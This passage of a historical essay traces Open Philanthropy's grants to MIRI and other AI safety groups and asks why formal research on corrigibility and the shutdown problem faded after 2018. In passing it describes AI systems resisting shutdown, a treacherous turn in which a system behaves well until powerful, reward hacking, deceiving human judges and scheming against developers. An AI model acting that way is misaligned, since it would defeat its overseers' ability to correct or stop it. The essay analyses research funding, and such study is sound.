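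Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It thought a case existed for any annual figure between zero and that amount, and chose $500,000 for one year as the sum that would best signal its attitude. Several considerations kept the figure above zero:

- Its own assessment was uncertain. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.
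- MIRI had been early in explaining why advanced AI might pursue the wrong goals, and the advisers and staff agreed that this deserved some reward.
- MIRI brought technical people into the field, and its unusually pessimistic views added variety.
- MIRI had announced a second research agenda in May 2016, on machine learning, which the reviewers might come to like better.
- Senior staff at MIRI had given the review a great deal of time.

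Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant the following year, but said it was unlikely to keep renewing it two or three years later without a stronger case for the research.

The published doubts may have discouraged other donors for a while. With four days left in its autumn 2016 fundraiser, MIRI had about $384,000, which Soares estimated was 35% to 60% of what it would have expected based on past drives. He worried that supporters thought Open Philanthropy would now pay for everything, or wanted them to give less. The drive raised $589,248 from 251 donors, about $160,000 short of its basic target. Donations in November and December made up the difference.

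### Dewey's credences and Soares's reply

In its 2016 explanation, Open Philanthropy criticised the whole Agent Foundations agenda, which formally included corrigibility, based on five items from one part of it. In 2017 Dewey explained his own views in more detail and limited them to highly reliable agent design.

Dewey first reconstructed MIRI's case. Advanced AI will have enormous effects, and with some systems people will be unable to intervene after a certain point. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic. Researchers therefore need that account before anyone builds such a system. Dewey accepted that the effects would be enormous and that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic. He also shared MIRI's dissatisfaction with the existing theories, but he doubted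 that this research would supply the missing account in a form that anyone could apply.

He had two main reasons. First, he knew of no case in which researchers had used a complete mathematical description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix its faults. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, was the obvious test, and it did not seem to have helped with any real system. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI was promising. Second, the research had won fewer strong advocates than he would have expected if it were very promising, even among AI researchers who thought carefully about the risks.

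For these two reasons, Dewey thought it about 20% likely that the work would significantly help researchers build safe advanced AI if it matured and people did little other alignment research. But Christiano was developing ways to train AI systems to reason as people demonstrate or approve, and Dewey thought it about 75% likely that research of this kind was more promising. If it succeeded, highly reliable agent design would have little to add. This lowered his estimate to about 10%, the figure he considered relevant to a funder's decision.

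He thought ten per cent was still enough to justify some funding, especially since few other funders or researchers were likely to take up the subject. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size for the purpose, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to expand this work. He also thought the research was less useful than other safety work for bringing machine-learning researchers into the field.

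Soares called the reconstruction a decent summary and rewrote one step. He was concerned about early design choices that look small but later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared these choices to the early 1970s decision to mark the end of text in the C programming language with a null character instead of storing its length, which was still a major source of security holes decades later. He did not think that AI code had to be free of bugs, or that every small flaw led to disaster. He thought the most likely failures were undramatic ones, in which a team failed to build advanced AI at all, or saw plainly that its system was misaligned but could not fix it in a reasonable time.

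On the lack of precedents, Soares said that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used, and that the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes offered better examples of useful theory. Machine-learning researchers justify their methods with Bayesian reasoning, and he hoped a good theory of logical uncertainty would become similarly useful. He thought that understanding how a system reasons would help with many failures at once and would be particularly hard to improvise late in development.

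Dewey and Soares seem to have been arguing about different things the research might produce. Rice and Manheim distinguish four arguments for this research. The most modest is that it has some incidental use. Another, which they call deconfusion, is that safe AI depends on people becoming less confused about agents, even if no exact theory results. The other two require a theory precise enough to build a safe agent from the ground up, or to predict what any given agent will do. Dewey's complaint about complete mathematical descriptions applies mainly to those two. Rice and Manheim list Soares among those who have argued for deconfusion, and his reply to Dewey also reads as an argument for it.

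Dewey's comparison with Christiano's programme also had weaknesses. Researchers had criticised MIRI's ideas for years, but few had examined Christiano's, and one commenter suggested that his programme might look better only because its faults had not yet been found. Christiano answered that his proposal was more concrete and so easier to criticise, and that MIRI would face many of the same problems. Someone also pointed out that all four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it, so they might share a blind spot. Christiano, however, had started with MIRI's approach before moving away from it.

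Dewey had a higher opinion of corrigibility than of highly reliable agent design. He answered the objection that AI researchers had shown little interest in the latter because MIRI's odd style and distance from universities put them off. If that were the reason, he argued, they should have ignored all of MIRI's ideas, but researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI were publishing on corrigibility and value specification, and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had consistently found these topics more promising. He took this as a sign that the lack of interest in highly reliable agent design reflected its merits. When a commenter suggested that a sudden jump in AI abilities would favour MIRI's research, Dewey replied that he currently preferred "a corrigibility kind of approach" and worried that trying to solve everything formally in advance would be riskier.

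That last remark is weak evidence of support for formal corrigibility theory. Dewey meant systems that learn from people how to reason and when to check with them, which is closer to Christiano's use of "corrigibility" than to the 2015 requirements. Still, the advisers' comparison shows that Open Philanthropy's objections to MIRI's theory did not extend to the shutdown problem as a research topic.

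MIRI had also brought the topic to Open Philanthropy's attention before the review, through excerpts from an email in which Yudkowsky used the off switch to illustrate progress in AI safety. In his account, people begin by joking that it might be dangerous to be the one holding the switch. The first advance is to realise that utility indifference is an open problem, and the next is to solve it for an agent with unlimited computing power. A version that works with real machine learning comes much later. Yudkowsky said that Armstrong's original proposal had "completely failed to work" but was still a lot of progress, because it gave people a definite problem to solve.

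MIRI's senior researcher thus regarded shutdown as a model problem, and Open Philanthropy's advisers preferred it to the topics under review, but MIRI put its best efforts elsewhere. Researchers trying to match a funder's preferences would have focused on shutdown, so MIRI's change of subject before 2016 is unlikely to have been an attempt to please Open Philanthropy.

### The grants after 2016

| Award | Amount | Period | How Open Philanthropy set the amount |
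|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Staff decision after the review |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend |
| February 2019, increased that November | $2,652,500 | Two years | Average of a committee's votes |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Average of a committee's votes |
| Total | $14,606,250 | | |

The table leaves out grants for narrower purposes. In June 2018 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 for stipends to programmers and other technical people who wanted to move into AI safety (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, 2018). MIRI expected each of them to need three to six months. Open Philanthropy also routed $100,000 and later $50,000 through MIRI to AI Impacts, a forecasting project with its own budget.

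Open Philanthropy made the 2017 grant sooner than it had planned, and gave two reasons. The first was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the field generally regarded as outstanding. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had found nobody of comparable standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. The second was that it had since made more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like an outsized endorsement.

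Open Philanthropy raised its annual support for MIRI from $500,000 to $1.25 million, although the balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of the agenda. It did so because the new review had strengthened the case that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, since it differed so much from everything else. A sceptic who had bet $1,000 at even odds on Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI conceded that he had lost, and the winner had him pay the money to MIRI.

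According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, Open Philanthropy usually preferred to provide no more than half of an organisation's budget, so that the organisation would not depend on it too heavily. The grant was conditional on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy was willing to consider giving more if MIRI could spend it well and find matching support.

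Much of the increase was therefore due to a single piece of work on logical uncertainty. If MIRI's researchers learned anything from the 2017 grant about which subjects to pursue, it was that highly reliable agent design could attract funding after all. But MIRI had started on logical induction well before the grant, and because the money was for general support, MIRI could have spent it on corrigibility.

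For the next two grants, no single officer chose the figure. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support consisted of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers. It dealt with some of the largest grantees in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the procedure:

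1. The organisations submit materials, which the members review.
2. The members meet to discuss them, including how much more money each organisation could use.
3. Each member divides a set budget among the organisations, and may hold some back for later.
4. Open Philanthropy averages the members' divisions, and the averages become the grants.

Open Philanthropy averaged the committee members' proposed amounts, rather than deciding by majority or consensus, to leave room for individual judgement. Averaging lets an enthusiastic minority raise the amount. If three members proposed $1 million, $2 million and $6 million, the average would be $3 million, although two of the three wanted to give less. Open Philanthropy set up the committee because it found grant sizes hard to settle and thought it was not overseeing these organisations as closely as it should, given how much of their funding it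 provided. It also cautioned that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated the organisations. It ended the committee in February 2022.

The committee members were comparing whole organisations, so the later sums are poor evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought about any line of research. Its only comment on the merits in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) is that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and it repeated this comment for the 2020 grant. Neither grant depended on a new technical review. Both came after MIRI's nondisclosure policy of November 2018, so the committee was willing to fund research that outsiders could no longer read.

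MIRI called the 2020 grant its largest to date. About $6.24 million was to come from Open Philanthropy's main funders and $1.46 million from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX who had agreed to support Open Philanthropy's work on long-term risks. Open Philanthropy later ended the partnership with Delo, but other funders supplied his share and MIRI received the same amount. Including about $1.06 million still to come from the 2019 grant, MIRI expected $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy in 2020 and 2021, roughly 60% of its predicted budget. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had aimed to provide half.

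### The grant refused in 2016

In October 2016 MIRI had seven technical researchers. Four to six more would have increased its research staff by more than half, in a field where a single author could account for several years' output. Open Philanthropy's refusal would matter a great deal to the history of corrigibility if the new researchers had been likely to work on it.

MIRI's stated priorities suggest that corrigibility was not its main focus. In its 2016 appeal to donors, MIRI said that it concentrated on how AI systems reason and plan, more than on their goals or their input and output channels. It also avoided problems that it thought universities and companies were well placed to solve, and it hoped that the wider field of AI would take up error tolerance, which included corrigibility. Soares had set MIRI a benchmark for 2020 in highly reliable agent design: a version of AIXI that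 treats the agent as part of the world it reasons about.

MIRI's actual hires support the same conclusion. Between August 2015 and October 2016 it hired Andrew Critch, Garrabrant and Ryan Carey, and arranged for Demski and Mihály Bárász to join full time. By the following summer, according to MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), it had added Marcello Herreshoff, Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, and Demski had started work. Of these eight, only Carey wrote one of the formal papers on corrigibility counted for these years. At that rate, four to six more hires would have added less than one author on the subject. Eight people are too few for a reliable rate, and MIRI had wanted its next recruits after Demski and Bárász to work on machine learning, which might have changed the mix of subjects. But even one more author would have been noticeable between 2018 and 2021, when Holtman was the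 only one.

The refusal also delayed MIRI's growth more than it prevented it. In 2017 an investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum gave MIRI $1.01 million, its largest donation up to then. From October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $1.25 million a year, nearly the $1.5 million it had turned down about a year earlier. At the end of 2017, MIRI (2017) wrote that it could expand its research team quickly "if we can find suitable hires", and it aimed to add around ten research staff in two years. The following summer, during what it called its biggest-ever hiring push, MIRI (2018) announced two new research staff.

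Money was therefore no longer MIRI's main constraint when formal papers on corrigibility stopped appearing in 2018. A shortage might have prevented a paper or two in 2017, but that year had the most papers in the count.

A larger grant would probably not have helped researchers outside MIRI either. Soares had told Open Philanthropy that once MIRI had $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves, it would put any further money into prizes for open technical questions in AI safety, ideally totaling $5 million. Such prizes might have drawn outsiders to the shutdown problem. But MIRI was spending about $2 million a year, so an extra $1.5 million would have brought it only to the middle of that range, leaving nothing for prizes.

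All four of Open Philanthropy's large grants to MIRI were for general support, which let MIRI choose what to work on. A smaller grant restricted to corrigibility might have done more. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought the topic more promising than the papers they had reviewed, and Soares and Fallenstein were still at MIRI in 2016.

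## Open Philanthropy's support for machine-learning safety

In March 2017, about half a year after its first grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, twice what it gave MIRI over five years. It also funded university laboratories, doctoral students and new nonprofits to do AI safety research, mostly experimental. Open Philanthropy could therefore have drawn people away from corrigibility without refusing to fund it.

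### Where the money went

The table shows the main grants for technical research outside MIRI from 2016 to 2022. It leaves out policy, forecasting, training schemes and many smaller research awards. The class of each grant depends on the purpose Open Philanthropy recorded or, where it left the subject open, on the recipient's usual work:

- **Experimental** grants paid for training, testing or inspecting machine-learning systems.
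- **Theoretical** grants paid for definitions, proofs and arguments that need no trained system.
- **Mixed** grants covered both kinds of work.

| Recipient | Awarded | Amount ($ million) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | August 2016 | 5.56 | Mixed |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | 30.00 | Experimental |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA) | July 2017 | 2.40 | Experimental |
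| Percy Liang, Stanford | 2017 | 1.34 | Experimental |
| Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley | October 2017 | 1.45 | Experimental |
| AI Fellowship, four classes of doctoral students | 2019 to 2022 | 7.47 | Mixed |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley | December 2019 | 1.11 | Mixed |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, renewal | January 2021 | 11.36 | Mixed |
| Percy Liang, renewal | 2021 | 1.50 | Experimental |
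| Redwood Research | November 2021 | 9.42 | Experimental |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, through a partner charity | February 2022 | 1.13 | Mixed |
| Alignment Research Center, two grants | March and November 2022 | 1.52 | Theoretical |
| Projects on deep-learning systems | April 2022 | 16.60 | Experimental |
| Redwood Research, renewal | August 2022 | 10.70 | Experimental |
| Center for AI Safety | November 2022 | 5.16 | Experimental |

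These grants come to about $107 million, which divides as follows:

| Class | Amount ($ million) | Share | Share without OpenAI | Share with MIRI added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 78.6 | 74% | 63% | 65% |
| Mixed | 26.6 | 25% | 35% | 22% |
| Theoretical | 1.5 | 1% | 2% | 13% |

OpenAI is the most doubtful entry because its grant was for general support. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* describes most of OpenAI's work at the time as advancing AI research, so much of the money may have paid for no safety research. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, counts as theoretical, although it was also testing language models by late 2022. Steinhardt's grant covered robustness, value learning and ways of combining people's preferences, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. Researchers study the last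 two both mathematically and by experiment. Liang's group also does some theory, but moving both Stanford grants to the mixed class would shift the shares by less than three percentage points.

MIRI received about nine-tenths of the money Open Philanthropy gave to purely theoretical groups, so MIRI's decisions about what to study or keep private affected nearly all the theory Open Philanthropy funded.

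Open Philanthropy had committed about $41 million of the $107 million by October 2017, shortly before formal papers on corrigibility stopped appearing, so the grants could have steered the field. But most of the recipients were already machine-learning researchers, and paying them to work on safety did not in itself draw anyone away from corrigibility.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Open Philanthropy had indicated what it wanted to fund before it announced anything for MIRI. In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five research problems about accidents in machine-learning systems. They illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

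1. **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because going through it is faster.
2. **Reward hacking.** Rewarded for seeing no mess, it covers the mess up or stops looking.
3. **Scalable supervision.** It must learn what to throw away when its owner has time to check only a few of its decisions.
4. **Safe exploration.** It should experiment with mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
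5. **Distributional shift.** Habits that are safe in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

None of these is the shutdown problem. The closest is side effects, which Krakovna and Turner later developed impact measures to address. Resistance to a stop button would also have fitted the list, since DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* included a stop button in a small simulation the following year. But the listed problems had the advantage that machine-learning researchers could recognise them in systems they were already building.

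Within days, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, praised the work in a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Karnofsky 2016). He recommended it to readers who wanted to know what research Open Philanthropy "would be most excited to fund" in this area. He disclosed that four of its six authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy, the same four who reviewed MIRI's papers that year.

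Open Philanthropy based its funding on the judgement of the advisers, who had chosen these problems as working researchers. None of them had been writing about shutdown. After June 2016, anyone looking for a grant could see that projects on these problems had a better chance.

### The case for enlarging the field

Open Philanthropy was also trying to increase the number of people who understood both machine learning and its risks. Daniel Dewey wrote in 2017 that he expected this to account for most of the value of its technical AI safety grants at the time. This reasoning favours well-known laboratories, because their students go on to run their own groups. A grant that interests a few of those students in safety may matter more than the papers it pays for. MIRI's theory had few advocates, so it did badly by this measure.

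The grant to MILA, the Montreal institute led by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, shows how much weight this argument carried. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) describes awards of $1.6 million over four years to Bengio and his colleagues and $800,000 to two professors at McGill University. Open Philanthropy gave Bengio the full $400,000 a year he had said he could use for AI safety. Its main reason was that many of the most talented machine-learning researchers spent time in his laboratory before moving on.

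Some of Open Philanthropy's advisers had reservations about Bengio's research plan. Open Philanthropy was "not especially concerned", because it considered disagreement about the best directions normal in a new field. It left his group free to choose other projects and said the grant would probably be worthwhile even if he pursued exactly what he had proposed. It did warn that it would probably not renew MILA's grant if half or more of the money went to unpromising directions. The advisers' doubts about MIRI were stronger and had helped to hold its first grant to a third of the annual sum under discussion. But Open Philanthropy was also more willing to accept doubtful research from a group that trained many machine-learning students.

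Open Philanthropy's account of Liang's grant named three goals for a series of awards to leading AI researchers: a supply of younger researchers, progress on technical problems, and a more established field. It mentioned the supply of younger researchers again when it renewed his support, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*.

One objection to this argument is that a subject with few followers gets little money, and so continues to attract few followers. Dewey partly anticipated this, and wanted enough of MIRI's theory work to continue for AI researchers to encounter it and perhaps become advocates. He also insisted that popularity alone could not justify a research direction, which had to be among the most promising available.

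He also recognized that good work can be neglected. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. He did not apply this explanation to highly reliable agent design, because he had no comparable independent evidence that the work was good. Reviewers had also generally described MIRI's papers accurately, so their verdicts were less likely to be the result of misunderstanding.

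Dewey saw the growing pool of researchers as some protection in case he was wrong about theory. If poor understanding of how AI systems reason left the systems open to unforeseen failures, he thought some of those failures would probably appear in early, weaker systems, where people who cared about alignment would notice them. The exception was what Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is powerful enough not to.

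That exception matters for shutdown because an agent that plans well has little reason to resist being shut down until it can succeed. Experiments on weak systems might therefore miss the problem. This is a reason to do the theory early, and the case for enlarging the field does not rebut it.

### Grants that could have paid for corrigibility

Open Philanthropy funded the group that had published most on corrigibility outside MIRI and Oxford. In August 2016, its first large AI safety grant provided $5.56 million over five years to launch Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Russell and Hadfield-Menell had introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning that June, before the grant, but *The Off-Switch Game* and *Should Robots Be Obedient?* came after it.

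Dragan, a co-author of both papers, then received a separate grant with Levine. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*, each was to spend about 20% of their time on the project over four years, with four graduate students. They planned to study how a badly specified objective leads robots to misbehave, but they were free to change direction and could have returned to the off switch under those terms.

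The Berkeley group wrote none of the formal corrigibility papers counted for 2018 to 2022, although Open Philanthropy doubled the centre's annual support in 2021. This is good evidence that the lack of papers was not simply due to a shortage of money. The group had relevant experience, a sympathetic funder and considerable freedom, but it moved on to other questions, as Hadfield-Menell did in 2019 with his work on incomplete contracts. Its funders may still have influenced its interests in ways that no grant record would show.

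Open Philanthropy mentioned corrigibility by name in its programme for doctoral students. *AI Fellowship* lists it among the desirable features of methods for learning an objective, meaning that people should be able to correct or override an AI system at every stage of its learning. It suggests doing this through lifelong learning, in which the system treats its operators' actions as evidence about its objective. This is close to the Berkeley approach, and it does not answer Carey's 2017 counterexample.

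Fellows received $40,000 a year, another $10,000 for research expenses, and their tuition. They could change topics. Open Philanthropy listed formal verification among its example topics and encouraged applications on subjects it had not listed. In announcing the 2022 class, it noted that one fellow, Johannes Treutlein, had described an interest in both empirical and theoretical research.

But the fellowship was open only to doctoral students in AI or machine learning, which excluded most mathematicians and philosophers. Open Philanthropy also chose only four fellows from 397 applicants in 2021. When it drew up its examples, it had started from the assumption that people would build powerful AI with the methods already in common use, which favours questions about trained networks over questions about ideal agents.

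In *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017), an adviser to Open Philanthropy, planned to give about $120,000 that year to independent researchers, especially for topics outside the usual range of machine learning. He stressed that the fund had no connection with the organisations that employed him or took his advice. One of his suggested questions was what it would mean, formally, for corrigibility to be an attractor. The idea is that a roughly corrigible AI would help people find and fix its remaining faults, so small errors in its design would shrink over time. The question is whether that is true and how close to corrigible the system must be at the start.

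Christiano's fund requested work on formal corrigibility theory, in his sense of "corrigibility", and was a twentieth of the size of the MILA grant. He awarded Carey $10,000, but the list of awards does not give Carey's subject. Christiano later stopped making grants.

### The 2021 request for proposals

In 2021 Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal of Open Philanthropy requested proposals for alignment projects that work with deep-learning systems. Anyone, including people with no institution, could apply for up to $1 million over up to two years. It was Open Philanthropy's first open call for alignment projects on this scale.

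Beckstead and Bergal worried that AI systems more capable than people might pursue power in unintended ways. They described four ways that training large neural networks on rewards assigned by people could go wrong. People might be unable to judge complicated behaviour well enough to reward it correctly. A system might learn to deceive the people judging it. It might behave well in training and then competently pursue the wrong goal in a new setting. Or it might behave well in training so that people would deploy it.

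Open Philanthropy asked for proposals in four directions:

- **Measuring and forecasting risks**, such as reward hacking and abilities that appear suddenly as models grow.
- **Techniques for enhancing human feedback**, so that people can supervise tasks too difficult or expensive for them to judge directly.
- **Interpretability**, meaning the study of how the inside of a neural network produces its behaviour.
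- **Truthful and honest AI**, meaning models that avoid false statements and accurately report what they believe.

None of the directions covered theories of agency or the shutdown problem. A corrigibility theorist was eligible and could easily have explained the subject's relevance, since an agent that resists shutdown is keeping power it was not meant to have, but fitting the project into a direction would have been harder. Proposals had to concern deep-learning systems and set out steps, including any experiments. A test of whether larger language models resist correction more strongly would have suited the first direction. Holtman's lack of an employer was no obstacle, but his proofs about a reward-maximising agent would not have fitted any of the directions.

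The results fit this reading. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists $16.6 million for recipients who include 24 named researchers. Eight worked on truthful and honest AI, seven on human feedback, six on interpretability and two on measuring risks, and one was listed under "Other". One of the eight was Hadfield-Menell, by then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had written formal corrigibility papers but received money through this request for work on truthful and honest AI.

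The directions were not strict limits. An earlier version of the list, in Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, put the total at $14.5 million and named two recipients outside the four directions, Chelsea Finn of Stanford and James Payor, who was listed without an institution. A persistent theorist might also have been funded this way.

Open Philanthropy's request for proposals came too late to explain why formal work stopped in 2018. At most, it failed to revive that work. It may also have strengthened younger researchers' existing preference for experimental work, because it called for experiments on neural networks just as a large amount of money became available.

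### Criticism of the funder's taste

Critics had raised the question of bias as early as 2017, in the discussion of Dewey's explanation of his views on MIRI. One commenter observed that Open Philanthropy did not seem to have consulted technical advisers on OpenAI's grant as it had on MIRI's. The criticism has some force, because OpenAI's grant, by far the larger, appears to have had the less demanding technical review. But Open Philanthropy was paying for influence over an organisation it expected to matter, rather than judging OpenAI mainly on its papers. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that the grant began a partnership in which Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversaw its safety and governance work.

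In August 2021, Open Philanthropy posted a draft of its request for proposals for comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, but warned that it was unlikely to add or remove research directions at that stage. The final version raised the maximum grant from $750,000 to $1 million. Commenters could thus affect the terms, but a theorist who objected that a subject was missing was probably too late.

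In October 2024, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* made a more general complaint. It sorted Open Philanthropy's grants by subject, mostly from their names, and concluded that very few went directly to making AI systems aligned, controllable or safe by design. Most paid for training people, forecasting, or measuring what models can do. Excluding evaluations of models, it found $62.1 million for 2022 and projected $10.8 million for 2024. The 2022 grants in the table above come to about $37 million, three-fifths of that total, which suggests roughly how much the table omits. The author acknowledged that sorting by name is crude, and was asking for more direct safety work of every kind, with theory as only one example.

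Open Philanthropy's staff have offered a more practical explanation for gaps in its grantmaking. Ajeya Cotra said in a forum discussion that she was the only person at the organization who focused primarily on funding technical research, and that she had begun making grants in November 2022. Dewey had earlier held a similar position for several years. With so few people assessing proposals, Open Philanthropy could most easily fund subjects that its staff and advisers already understood, which would disadvantage an obscure branch of mathematics even if nobody there thought badly of it. This explanation also fits Dewey's remark in 2017 that technical safety grants usually took a lot of staff time, whereas MIRI could have expanded its work with money alone.

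### Theory in the calls of 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy's next broad technical call, *Request for Proposals* (2025), was more receptive to theory. It offered about $40 million over five months for 21 research areas. One group of areas, "Trust from first principles", was based on the observation that people trust nuclear power plants and rockets because validated theories explain how they behave. One of its two areas was estimating the probability that a model will do something too rare to appear in testing. The other was the theory of why training produces models that generalise well or badly, and how likely it is to produce ones that scheme against their developers.

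Both areas concern trained neural networks. No area on the list dealt with the design of an agent that accepts shutdown, although one reason Open Philanthropy gave for its worries was that AI systems "sometimes take strategic action to avoid being turned off". By then, experiments had shown some of the behaviour that corrigibility theory had predicted, as Dewey had hoped early systems would. A corrigibility theorist's best chance of funding was probably the category for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, but Open Philanthropy warned that it would set a high bar for that category and for conceptual work on the risks. It also admitted that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew.

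Open Philanthropy has funded other mathematics related to safety. It lists a 2025 grant to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it ran a funding call on AI governance that closed in January 2026. Trainees placed with its technical team might write part of a future request for proposals, according to MATS's undated *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

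## MIRI's change of research programme and its nondisclosure policy

Open Philanthropy's money for pure theory went almost entirely to MIRI, which published assessments of its own progress. Each year Soares predicted how much progress MIRI would make in each area of its agenda and afterwards rated the result, at first in words and later on a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable). For error tolerance, the area that contained corrigibility, he predicted 3 for both 2015 and 2016 but rated the result 1 each time. In March 2017 he predicted 1 for the rest of the year.

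The scores are rough, because each reflects only the year's most important result, and a low prediction could mean either that MIRI planned to spend little time on an area or that it expected the area to be hard. But they show that MIRI was disappointed with this work before its income jumped in 2017.

### Error tolerance in 2015 and 2016

Corrigibility was a mid-level priority at MIRI in 2015, according to MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016). Its researchers tried to build better models of corrigible agents but managed only small repairs to existing ideas. MIRI suggested that corrigibility might be "not as tractable a problem as we thought", or that it might have to wait for progress on logical uncertainty, because a good model of a corrigible AI may need to represent its operators as unsure what their own preferences imply.

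MIRI published this doubt in July 2016, before it announced its first grant from Open Philanthropy. But in the same passage it said it had become more optimistic, partly because of recent advances in logical uncertainty and partly because of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the Berkeley approach that Carey later criticised. It planned to give error tolerance more attention.

The second year went no better. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) lists two pieces of work on error tolerance: a write-up of two problems with one version of utility indifference, and time spent discussing and criticising the Berkeley approach. MIRI said its investigations were still very preliminary and its researchers had spent much of the year writing up earlier results. Soares considered the time spent drafting papers one of MIRI's main mistakes of 2016, and MIRI planned to write fewer in 2017. MIRI therefore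 first wanted to publish less because writing papers took time away from research.

In 2016 MIRI also had a $75,000 grant for corrigibility that it could not use. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity had awarded it for a project with Stuart Russell and a new postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, but MIRI could not fill the position in time and the project was cancelled. This was one small grant and one vacancy, but it is direct evidence that corrigibility research was short of people in 2016 even where funding was available.

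### How the category disappeared

Scott Garrabrant took over MIRI's predictions for 2018 and reorganised the categories (*2018 research plans and predictions*, 2018). He grouped most of MIRI's work on error tolerance, value specification and Vingean reflection (trust in smarter successors) under "robust delegation", the problem of building a capable agent that people can trust with a task. He also scored the old categories once more. Each cell in the table gives the prediction, then the score.

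| Year | Error tolerance | Vingean reflection | Value specification | Robust delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3, scored 1 | 3, scored 3 | 1, scored 1 | 3, scored 3 |
| 2016 | 3, scored 1 | 1, scored 4 | 3, scored 2 | 3, scored 4 |
| 2017 | 1, scored 2 | 1, scored 4 | 1, scored 1 | 1, scored 4 |
| 2018 | 2, no score | 2, no score | 1, no score | 2, scored 1 |

From 2015 to 2017, the score for robust delegation is the highest of the three older scores, which is always the one for Vingean reflection, because MIRI scored by the most important result. Two years of failure on error tolerance therefore appear under the new heading as modest and then modest-to-strong progress. MIRI warned that the new categories made its 2016 predictions look more accurate than they had been, because it had expected progress on error tolerance and value specification but made it on Vingean reflection instead.

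Progress on error tolerance was slightly better than predicted in 2017, and MIRI counted Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* among its noteworthy results in robust delegation that year. For 2018, MIRI scored only the combined category, which fell to 1. Its most significant public result in that category concerned agents that trust their successors. Garrabrant then stopped making predictions, because more of the research had stayed private in 2018 than he had expected and he could not tell what MIRI would release in 2019. After that, there was no public measure of MIRI's progress on corrigibility, even as part of a combined category.

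### The machine-learning agenda

MIRI had meant to work on error tolerance through a second research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. MIRI (2016) announced in May that half of its team, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, would spend most of their time on the project for at least a year. The three wrote the agenda with Yudkowsky, on the assumption that advanced AI would resemble the machine-learning systems of the day. It set out eight problems, including how a system could notice that its training data leave a new case undecided and alert its users, and how to train a system to imitate people well. The first three problems concerned agents that act on their users' short-term preferences, an idea closer to Christiano's sense of "corrigibility" than to the requirements of 2015.

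In August 2016 MIRI said that the agenda focused mainly on error tolerance and value specification, which made both much higher priorities. It expected progress from Taylor, LaVictoire, Critch, Armstrong and Carey. Fallenstein, who co-wrote *Corrigibility* (2015), was to work on logical uncertainty and related theory. Yudkowsky and Soares were to divide their time between research and writing.

The idea for the AAMLS agenda came from inside MIRI. *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, a personal statement by Taylor, who led the project, dates the idea to around March 2016, when Taylor came to think that safety researchers should spend more time on machine-learning systems. Karnofsky recommended *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to prospective grantees later, in June. Open Philanthropy was reviewing MIRI that year, so its preferences may have had some indirect influence, and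 MIRI hoped the agenda would interest machine-learning researchers.

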